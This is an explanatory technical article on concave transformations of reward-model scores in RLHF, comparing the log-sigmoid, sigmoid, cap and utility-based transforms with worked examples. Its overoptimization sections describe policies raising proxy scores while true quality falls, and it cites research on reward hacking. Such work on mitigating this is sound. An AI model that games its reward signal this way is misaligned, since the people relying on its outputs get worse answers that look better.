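# Concave transformations of reward-model scores in preference-based fine-tuning

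## How reward-model scores are learned and optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers people prefer. Developers first collect human judgements on pairs of responses and train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score that agrees with those judgements. They then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce responses that score highly. A concave transformation changes the scores between these two stages. Developers pass each score through an increasing curve whose slope never rises, such as the log-sigmoid, and train the policy on the result. A point gained at the top of the original scale then usually adds less to the transformed score than a point gained at the bottom. Whether this helps depends on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

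### Scores from comparisons

Raters see a prompt x and two responses to it, and they pick the one they like better. They give no marks. To get from picks to scores, most developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each response y has a score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

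P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% preference. A gap of 1 between the scores gives 73%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.4 gives almost 99%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 90% preference, or odds of nine to one, corresponds to a gap of ln 9, about 2.2.

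The reward model learns its scores from preferences between pairs of responses. The network scores both responses in a pair, and the loss is −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). If the winner is ahead by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 2.2 points, the loss is 2.3, and the update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

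Only score differences enter the loss, so although the network outputs a definite score for each response, the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 3 and 5, and two answers to a legal question −40 and −38. Both pairs imply the same 88% preference for the second answer, and nothing in the training data shows that the legal answers are worse than the cooking answers. Adding a constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x, even a different constant for each prompt, would fit the data exactly as well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), who proposed the log-sigmoid transform in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, conclude that only score differences are meaningful as preferences.

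The Bradley–Terry model can also misrepresent raters' preferences. If they prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C almost 99% of the time. If the real figure is 90%, no set of scores reproduces all three numbers. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), exact scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and practitioners fit the model whether or not that holds. Even when it does hold, the scores may not measure quality. A consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the model perfectly and becomes part of the score as if it were quality.

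### The training objective

Fine-tuning should raise the score without wrecking the abilities that the model already had. The starting model is the base policy, π0, which developers have normally trained on example answers before this stage. To keep the new policy π close to it, they charge for the distance between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), summed over all responses y

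This is zero when the policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π0 rarely gives. The standard objective is then to maximise, averaged over prompts,

E[u(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π0)

Here u is the training signal. In ordinary RLHF, u is the score r itself; with a transform, u is the curve applied to r. The KL coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain that the policy hardly moves if λ is too large, and that it overfits the score and loses coherence and topicality if λ is too small.

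If π could be any probability distribution at all, the problem would have an exact answer:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/λ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, substitute it back. For a single prompt the objective becomes λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest, zero, only when π equals π*. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it runs over every possible text, so developers search over the network's parameters instead and hope to land near π*.

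As a simple example of the formula, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The base policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the responses score 0, 2.2 and 4.4 respectively. With u = r and λ = 1, the factors exp(u/λ) are 1, 9.0 and 81.5. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.6, 2.7 and 8.1, and dividing by their sum, 11.45, gives the trained policy's probabilities.

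| Response | Base probability | Score | Trained, λ = 0.5 | Trained, λ = 1 | Trained, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| B | 30% | 2.2 | 3.5% | 23.6% | 37.5% |
| C | 10% | 4.4 | 96.4% | 71.1% | 37.5% |

At λ = 1, the average score rises from 1.10 to 3.65 with a KL divergence of 1.21, for a net value of 2.44. A policy that always answered C would score 4.40, but its KL divergence would be 2.30, for a net value of 2.10. The best policy therefore keeps some of the original variety in its answers, but less as λ falls.

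### PPO, GRPO and the gap to the ideal

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of two algorithms that recur in work on transforms for training the policy to score higher. PPO samples responses from the current policy and makes a response more likely if it did better than a second learned network, the value function, had predicted. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which removes the incentive for a large change in one update.

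*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. Each response's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Because GRPO normalises scores within each group, adding a constant to every score in the group or multiplying them all by a positive number has no effect. A transform can therefore affect training only by changing the relative spacing of the scores.

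One measurement suggests that trained policies do not get very close to π*. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model to give higher scores to headers, bold text and list markers. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 400 steps at three values of λ, using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. In the exponential solution, a small change in reward shifts behaviour in proportion to 1/λ, so quadrupling λ should have cut the eventual increase in formatting to a quarter, but it cut it only to about half. The early speed of the change barely depended on λ. The data are consistent with optimisation adding a hidden penalty of about 0.0065 to λ values between 0.0025 and 0.01. This penalty was not constant. In a follow-up test, it was 0.0029 when the reward for formatting was raised and absent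 when it was lowered. All of these results come from one small policy and one family of reward models. Still, π* is best read as the direction in which training moves the policy. Derivations that assume the policy reaches π* make an assumption that did not hold in these runs.

### Overoptimization

The reward model's score approximates people's preferences, so a policy can raise the score without better matching those preferences. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while independently judged quality falls.

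Researchers had often seen reward-model overoptimisation, but human judgements cost too much for anyone to measure it properly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They optimised with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

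The gold score rose, peaked and fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The curves followed d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning and d(α − βd) for best-of-n, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. The peaks are therefore at d = e^(α/β − 1) and d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β shrank smoothly as proxies grew, so larger reward models had a higher peak at a larger d. The team fixed the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

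Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. On this account very high scores are suspect, because the policy may have reached them by producing responses unlike those in the training comparisons. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting high proxy scores would also select for noise, and the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

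They also found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, and that its effect was like stopping early. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings, and they switched the penalty off in their other runs. They acknowledge a larger limitation of the synthetic setup, which is that a gold model cannot show how raters' choices differ from what people actually want.

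Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to test how much additional comparison data helps. The best gold score they reached grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. This evidence suggests that more data postpones the peak but is unlikely to eliminate the decline after it.

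*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes, so the pattern is not limited to PPO or to methods with a separate reward model. It also appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. For best-of-n and similar selection methods, the survey cites an argument that eventual decline is inevitable for a broad class of them. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, though each round gains less than the one before. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring do better on held-out comparisons, but they often lose that advantage once a policy trains against them.

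*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure the quality of DPO models. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for that particular formula.

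### Same ranking, different policy

A strictly increasing transform keeps the responses in the same order, so the transformed scores agree with the raters' picks exactly as often as the original scores did. The choice of transform still affects training, because the trained probabilities in the exponential solution depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

Replacing the score r with a·r + b, where a is positive, only rescales λ. The b cancels when Z(x) normalises the probabilities, and the a has the same effect as dividing λ by a. A curved transform generally can't be reproduced by changing λ. The table below repeats the toy case at λ = 1 but trains on the square root of the score, chosen only because it is easy to compute.

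| Response | Trained on r | Trained on √r | Trained on √(r + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2% | 21.9% | 49.8% |
| B | 23.6% | 48.3% | 34.6% |
| C | 71.1% | 29.8% | 15.6% |

The policy mostly answers C when trained on the raw score and mostly answers B when trained on its square root, although C still has the highest score. No value of λ would turn the first column into the second, because the raw scores are evenly spaced and training on them always multiplies the odds of B against A and the odds of C against B by the same factor. Training on the square root multiplies the odds of B against A by 4.4 and the odds of C against B by only 1.8.

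People use saturating transforms, whose slope falls towards zero at high scores, for one or both of two reasons. The first is to limit what the policy gains from extreme scores, so that training improves poor responses instead of pushing good ones towards scores where the reward model is unreliable. The second applies when the reward adds up several scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The transform is then meant to make the sum behave like a logical AND, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on the other.

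The scores in the last column of the table are 10, 12.2 and 14.4, each 10 higher than the earlier scores of 0, 2.2 and 4.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two sets fit the raters' picks equally well. Training on the raw score would give the same policy from either set. Training on the square root gives a policy that answers B about half the time with one set and A about half the time with the other, and the raters' picks can't show which is right. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out, any nonlinear transform is sensitive to this added constant, which the data don't identify. This is a problem for both groups, because the zero of the scale has to be fixed for each prompt before a curve has a definite meaning.

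## The log-sigmoid transform and where it comes from

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid transform in 2024, fix the zero of the scale with a reference score. For each prompt they choose a score r_ref(x) that marks a response as good enough, and they train the policy on

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

This is called the log-sigmoid-centred transform, or LSC. Many curves flatten at the top, but this one follows from an explicit statement of what fine-tuning should achieve, so that statement is worth examining.

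### Deriving the transform

Suppose a rater calls each response either good or not good, and write G = 1 for good. The goal is a policy that answers as the base policy does on the occasions when its answer is good. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

p(y | x, G = 1) = π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y) / p(G = 1 | x)

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. In principle, a developer could sample from this distribution without any training by drawing answers from the base policy until a rater says one is good. Fine-tuning should produce a policy that gives the same mix of answers in a single draw.

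Wang and colleagues then loosen the goal by raising the probability of being good to the power 1/λ:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/λ)

The KL-penalised objective has its maximum at π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/λ). This matches the target, which is proportional to π0(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/λ), only when u = log p(G = 1 | x, y), plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states that the maximum is unique as long as the average of exp(u/λ) over base responses is finite. LSC meets this condition because the log of a probability is never above zero, so the average is at most one.

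The remaining step is to get p(G = 1 | x, y) from a reward model. If raters had marked single responses as good or bad, a network trained on the marks would output the log-odds of "good", and u would be log σ(r). A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't output these log-odds, because only the difference between two of its scores corresponds to a probability. So Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that a rater would prefer to a chosen reference response, y_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this preference is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. The logarithm of this probability is the LSC formula.

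LSC produces the target policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and training reaches the maximum of the KL-penalised objective (their Theorem 1). The arbitrary constant that the comparisons leave open for each prompt no longer matters, because it appears in both r and r_ref and cancels.

If B is the reference in the earlier three-response prompt, the chances that A, B and C are good are 10%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying these by the base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing by the total gives a policy that answers A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. Training on the raw score at the same λ of 1 gave C 71% of the time.

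### Is conditioning the right goal?

The idea that KL-penalised training amounts to conditioning comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the base policy as a prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence that updates it. They also separate choosing the target distribution from getting a network to approximate it, two steps that reinforcement learning combines. Exponentiating the reward is the standard way to choose the target, they write, but there are others. For a dialogue system that must never swear, the target could be the base policy with every response that contains a swear word removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. LSC's target also reweights the base policy, but it scales each response's probability by its chance of being good instead of by one or zero.

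Conditioning is attractive because the target differs from the base policy only in how often it gives good answers. It is a modest goal, though, because two responses that are certain to count as good keep their relative frequencies from the base policy, even if one is much better than the other. A developer who wants the best answer the model can give would reject this goal or set a very demanding reference. But there is no stronger case for using the raw score by default. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, remark that exponential weighting by raw Bradley–Terry scores is not obviously a desirable target either. Veitch also co-wrote the LSC paper.

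### What the curve does to good and bad responses

The centred score is z = r − r_ref. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is the probability that a rater would prefer the reference. A small increase in the score therefore raises the transformed reward in proportion to that probability.

| Centred score z | Chance of beating the reference | u = log σ(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | −4.02 | 0.98 |
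| −2 | 11.9% | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88.1% | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Well below the reference, the curve is almost the straight line u = z, so training there is almost the same as training on the raw score. Well above it, the curve flattens just below zero. The curve has no floor, so it penalises a terrible response about as much as the raw score does. This shape fits a remark in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the human comparisons that Wang and colleagues later used. The paper says there is "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the training signal, and suggests penalising bad behaviour more strongly to improve the worst outputs.

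Wang and colleagues illustrate the flat part with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores are 4.60 (ln 99) and 6.91 (ln 999) points above the reference. At λ = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by exp(6.91 − 4.60), or about 10, while training on LSC multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

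They prefer the second figure because, when the reference is already good, a human would find little difference between the two responses and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a gap of 2.31 points means that raters who saw the two responses side by side would choose the second 91% of the time, which is a large difference. Either the raters can see a difference that has almost no bearing on whether a response is good, or the estimates of 0.99 and 0.999 are wrong. The first possibility raises the question of what "good" should mean. The second concerns error in the reward model, and it supports flattening the curve somewhere but doesn't favor the log-sigmoid in particular.

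### The exponent 1/λ

The target is exactly the base policy conditioned on a good response only when λ = 1. Wang and colleagues introduce the exponent λ for finer control over the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and the conditioning argument does not determine its value. Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged that their Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

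The exponent has a natural interpretation when 1/λ is a whole number. If 20 raters independently compare a response with the reference, the chance that all of them prefer it is p^20, so λ = 0.05 corresponds to conditioning on a unanimous panel of 20. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger panel, which also explains why the flattening weakens as λ falls. The chance that all 20 raters prefer a response is 82% if p = 0.99 and 98% if p = 0.999. With 100 raters, the chances are 37% and 90%. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of the 0.999 response relative to the 0.99 response if the policy reaches π*.

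| λ | Raw score | LSC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 10²⁰ | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.5 |

LSC remains far flatter than the raw score at every λ, but the preference it induces between two excellent responses grows from negligible to substantial as λ shrinks. The small values are the relevant ones, because the settings in the LSC paper's appendix correspond to λ between about 0.02 and 0.14 for LSC on helpfulness, or panels of 49 down to 7. For the raw score, λ ran from about 0.09 to 0.29. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller penalty with LSC to reach the same KL divergence, because the incentive to move away from the base policy fades once a response is good. They ran nothing near λ = 1, so their experiments did not test plain conditioning on a single verdict.

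Lowering λ also moves the point at which the curve flattens. For responses well above the reference, log σ(z) is close to −e^(−z), so dividing it by λ is the same as shifting the curve to the right by ln(1/λ), which is 3.0 points at λ = 0.05 and 4.6 at λ = 0.01. Tuning λ with the reference fixed therefore also changes how good a response must be before the policy stops gaining from further improvement.

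A weakness of the panel interpretation is that 20 real raters would make partly independent mistakes, whereas the formula raises one reward model's estimate to the 20th power. If that estimate is 5% too high, the response's weight is about 2.7 times what it should be.

The exponent has a clearer meaning under another definition of "good". Suppose a response is good if it outscores a fresh sample from the base policy, which happens with probability Q. Best-of-n sampling produces each response with probability density n · Q^(n−1) · π0. Gui and colleagues give this formula for continuous scores without ties, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same density. This density has the form of the LSC target, with Q in place of σ(r − r_ref) and n − 1 in place of 1/λ. The exponent is now the number of other samples the response had to beat, so λ = 0.05 corresponds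 to choosing the best of 21.

### What counts as good

Theorem 1 of the LSC paper depends on defining "good" as a rater's uncertain verdict, so a response exactly as good as the reference is judged good only half the time. The smooth curve comes entirely from this uncertainty. If raters were more consistent, the scores would spread further apart and the bend would look sharper relative to that spread. The paper's introduction instead describes a good response as one that scores above the reference. Taken literally, this makes the probability of being good either 0 or 1, so its logarithm is either zero or minus infinity, and the target would be the base policy with every response below the reference removed.

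The transform also depends on what a response is compared against. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rates a response by the probability that it outscores a fresh sample from the base model, rather than a fixed reference, and shows that training on the logarithm of this probability has the same solution as training to imitate best-of-n sampling. This probability depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require accurate Bradley–Terry probabilities, but it discards information about how far apart two responses are. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) averages a response's estimated win rates against other samples, on the grounds that a Bradley–Terry score often fails to measure how good a sample is even when it predicts people's choices accurately.

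LSC does need accurate probabilities, and the evidence that reward models provide them is mixed. The 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness paper compared reward-model scores with raters' choices. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted preference rates very well, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident. However, accuracy fell when both responses in a pair scored above a threshold, and it fell further as the threshold rose. Some of this drop is expected, since two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores and are harder to separate.

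Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) checked this more directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They compared the reward model's estimated probability that a trained policy's response beats a base response with how often DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model, preferred the policy's response. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above an estimate of about 0.8.

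If the same limit of 0.8 applied to LSC's reference, unreliable estimates could do little damage at λ = 1, because raising an estimate from 0.8 toward 1 multiplies a response's weight by at most 1.25. At λ = 0.05, that maximum is 1.25^20, or about 87, so training would still push the policy strongly into the range where the estimates no longer track the judge. LSC's reference is harder to beat than the ordinary base response that Fu and colleagues used, so the unreliable range probably begins below 0.8.

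### Setting the reference score

Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a reference that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and that lies where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. The three-response prompt shows what happens when the reference doesn't meet these criteria. Each column gives the policy at λ = 1 for a different reference.

| Response | Base policy | r_ref = −5 | r_ref = 2.2 | r_ref = 10 | Raw score |
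|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 59.9% | 20.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| B | 30% | 30.1% | 50.0% | 23.7% | 23.6% |
| C | 10% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |

If the reference is far too low, every response already scores near the maximum, which leaves little for training to improve. If it is far too high, all the responses fall on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the transform has almost no effect.

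For harmlessness, the team used the reward model's scores for canned refusals, such as variations of "I can't answer that", as the reference. A refusal is about as harmless as a response can be, so a policy gains little by scoring well above that reference. The reference is oddly strict in one respect, since an innocent answer that raters find just as harmless as a refusal passes only half the time.

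A refusal can't serve as the reference for helpfulness, so they used the base policy's own answers instead. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, scored them, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained two models to predict these two numbers from the prompt alone. Assuming that a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution, they set the reference at the 85th percentile, about 1.04 standard deviations above the predicted mean. This reference score doesn't have to belong to an actual response, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only scores. When they trained for both attributes at once, they lowered the reference to the base policy's median for best-of-n sampling, and to the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. They reasoned that the difficulty of satisfying both goals would keep the policy from reaching the flat part of the transform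 too early, and they expected that further tuning could improve on these choices.

A reference set at a fixed percentile is harder to beat on some prompts than on others. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average base response beats the 85th-percentile reference 37% of the time, but if the standard deviation is 2, it does so 11% of the time. The transform therefore curves noticeably over typical responses to the first prompt and is nearly straight over most responses to the second.

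### Centring and bending separately

LSC subtracts the reference from a score and then applies the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues tried each step on its own for the helpfulness task, and neither helped.

Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid gave the same performance as using the raw score. The exponential solution predicts this, because a constant subtracted from every score for a prompt cancels out.

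Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. They subtracted the scores of baseline responses during PPO and found substantial improvements, as judged by both GPT models and humans. Since the subtraction doesn't change the target policy, any gain must come from how training approaches that policy. One plausible explanation is lower variance, which Shen and colleagues list among the benefits. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, which they found enough for convergence, so a method that mainly speeds up or steadies training would show less advantage in their experiments.

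Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference did worse than using the raw score. It is the same as setting r_ref to 0 for every prompt, but zero has no particular meaning in scores learned from comparisons. In the earlier examples, the cooking answers scored 3 and 5, and the legal answers scored −40 and −38. At λ = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second answer by 7.4 for both questions. With the uncentred log-sigmoid, the factor is still 7.4 for the legal question but only 1.04 for the cooking question, because the cooking scores happen to be higher. Subtracting a reference for each prompt removes this dependence on the arbitrary level of its scores.

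The ablation covers one task and one small policy. Fu and colleagues found that the plain sigmoid and similar bounded curves also need centring, using a 2-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. The centred versions consistently won more comparisons than the uncentred ones, and using the score of one base response as the reference worked about as well as using the scores of ten.

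## Sigmoids, caps, thresholds and quantiles as alternative transforms

Subtracting a reference score sets the zero of the scale but doesn't determine the shape of the transform, and the log-sigmoid is only one option. Concavity, boundedness and saturation are separate properties, though people often use the terms interchangeably, and most proposed transforms have only some of them.

An increasing transform never gives a higher score a lower reward. The slope of a concave transform never rises, and the slope of a saturating transform falls towards zero at high scores. A bounded transform has both a ceiling and a floor. Being concave, saturating or bounded doesn't guarantee either of the other two. The logarithm is concave and saturating but has no ceiling. Rescaling scores linearly to run from 0 to 1 gives a bounded reward that doesn't saturate. The sigmoid is bounded and saturating but isn't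 concave over its whole range.

The table sorts the main proposals by these properties. Fu and colleagues proposed the sigmoid of the centred score, which they called Preference as Reward (PAR), and tested it alongside the cap, the clipping and the two linear rescalings. The Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) comes from Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. The last row is the rank that Balashankar and colleagues use in InfAlign. In the formulas, z is the centred score, and m, s, r_min and r_max are the running mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores during training.

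| Transform | Formula | Slope at the reference | Ceiling | Floor | Shape | Saturates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 1 | none | none | straight | no |
| LSC | log σ(z) | 0.5 | 0 | none | concave | yes |
| PAR | σ(z) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | convex below the reference, concave above | yes |
| Hard cap | min(r, c) | 1 if r_ref is below c, 0 if above | c | none | concave | yes, abruptly |
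| Clipping | r, held between m − s and m + s | 1 inside the limits | m + s | m − s | flat, then straight, then flat | yes, abruptly |
| Min-max | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 1/(r_max − r_min) | 1 | 0 | straight | no |
| Standardising | (r − m)/s | 1/s | none | none | straight | no |
| IRT | b(r − τ) up to τ; ((r − τ + 1)^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ) above τ | at τ: b just below, 1 just above | none if ρ ≤ 1; 1/(ρ − 1) if ρ > 1 | none | concave if b ≥ 1 | yes, if ρ > 0 |
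| Rank | share of base responses outscored | density of base scores at that point | 1 | 0 | S-shaped if base scores are normal | yes |

### Caps and rescalings

A hard cap is the simplest way to stop rewarding extreme scores. Fu and colleagues tried min(r, 5.0) and other caps. Responses above the cap all earn the same reward, so in the ideal solution they keep their relative frequencies from the base policy.

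LSC is a smooth version of a cap at the reference score. The two differ by at most 0.69, at z = 0, but this gap can matter because the ideal policy divides rewards by λ before exponentiating them. At λ = 0.05, LSC gives a response at the reference score about a millionth of the weight of one far above it, relative to their base probabilities, whereas the cap weights them equally.

A cap at a fixed raw score is also a problem because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary. A cap of 5 does nothing to the two legal answers that scored −40 and −38, but it would erase every difference on a prompt whose answers all scored above 5. Clipping is worse because it flattens scores at both ends. If most scores lie within a few points of zero, both legal answers fall below m − s and get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about which is better.

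Min-max rescaling and standardising are linear, so they preserve the relative spacing of the scores but can't make a gain at high scores count for less than the same gain at low scores. Dividing by the range of scores is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient λ by that range. If the policy finds higher-scoring responses and the running range widens from 10 to 20, the KL penalty effectively doubles. This may usefully restrain the policy without manual tuning, but it affects good and bad responses alike.

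### A threshold borrowed from economics

IRT changes the slope at a threshold, as a cap does, but it leaves some reward above it. The idea comes from utility functions, which economists use to describe how much satisfaction u(C) a person gets from an amount C of some good. The Inada conditions are a standard set of assumptions about such functions in the theory of economic growth. Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit them to a 1961 paper by Hirofumi Uzawa and explain them with bread:

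- More bread always gives more utility: u′(C) > 0.
- Each extra piece adds less than the one before: u″(C) < 0.
- The value of another piece falls to zero as the supply grows: u′(C) → 0 as C → ∞.
- For someone with no bread, the value of a first crumb is unlimited: u′(C) → ∞ as C → 0.

They want rewards to work in a similar way, so that repairing a dangerously low score matters a great deal and improving a satisfactory one matters little. A well-known function that meets all four conditions, for any ρ above zero, is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function:

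U(C) = (C^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ), or ln C when ρ = 1

The constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility function U has slope C^(−ρ), and it gets its name because its relative risk aversion, −C·U″/U′, equals ρ at every C. When ρ = 1, doubling C always adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to utility, whether the person started with one loaf or a hundred.

The function needs positive amounts, whereas reward-model scores are often negative. IRT therefore applies it only above a threshold τ and uses a straight line below:

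u(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

u(r) = b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

The added 1 makes the two pieces meet at zero, since U(1) = 0. It also means that IRT uses the economic function only from C = 1 upwards, where the slope is never more than 1. A line of slope b replaces the part between 0 and 1, where the slope grows without limit as C approaches 0. IRT therefore breaks the Inada condition for the low end. Below the threshold, an extra point is worth b however low the score, so IRT also breaks the condition that each extra unit adds less than the last.

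Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the harmlessness score but not the helpfulness score, and chose b = 2, ρ = 1 and τ = 0 by grid search. With these values, a one-point gain in the raw score adds 2 to the transformed score below the threshold τ and at most 1 above it. Setting b = 1 and ρ = 0 would give back the raw score, apart from a constant. Keeping b = 1 and raising ρ without limit would turn the curve into a hard cap at τ.

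At high scores, the slope falls to zero, as the Inada conditions require, but the reward has no ceiling at ρ = 1. It is then ln(r − τ + 1), which reaches 2.4 ten points above the threshold and 4.6 a hundred points above it. This flattening is gentler than LSC's. For the earlier pair of responses, which beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, IRT multiplies the odds of the better response by 5.6, compared with about 100,000 for the raw score and 1.05 for LSC. These figures put τ at the reference score and use a λ of 0.2, the weight Maura-Rivero and colleagues used.

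A more serious problem is that IRT uses the same threshold τ for every prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this "more principled and scalable" than LSC's prompt-specific references, but for scores learned from comparisons there is a good argument for the latter. The raw scores imply the same preference between the two cooking answers as between the two legal answers. At λ = 1, however, IRT with the chosen settings multiplies the odds of the second answer by 1.5 for the cooking question and by 55 for the legal question, only because the two pairs' scores are at different levels. Subtracting a reference for each prompt before applying IRT would remove this discrepancy.

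### The sigmoid

PAR uses a reference for each prompt, or several. Fu and colleagues sample M responses from the starting model, score them, and average the sigmoids:

u(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r_ref,m), summed over the M references

They used ten references by default. The average estimates how often the response would beat a reference.

Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because they wanted a reward that is bounded and that rises quickly at first before levelling off. Bounds help because PPO's value function learns by minimising squared errors. Very large rewards make these errors large and erratic, and the errors then feed into the policy's updates. They also prove that if the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts each later reward.

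With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. The sigmoid's reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so the variance it contributes can't exceed 0.25, which is a much tighter limit. Any reward confined to that range, including a min-max rescaled one, shares this advantage, but LSC doesn't because it has no lower bound.

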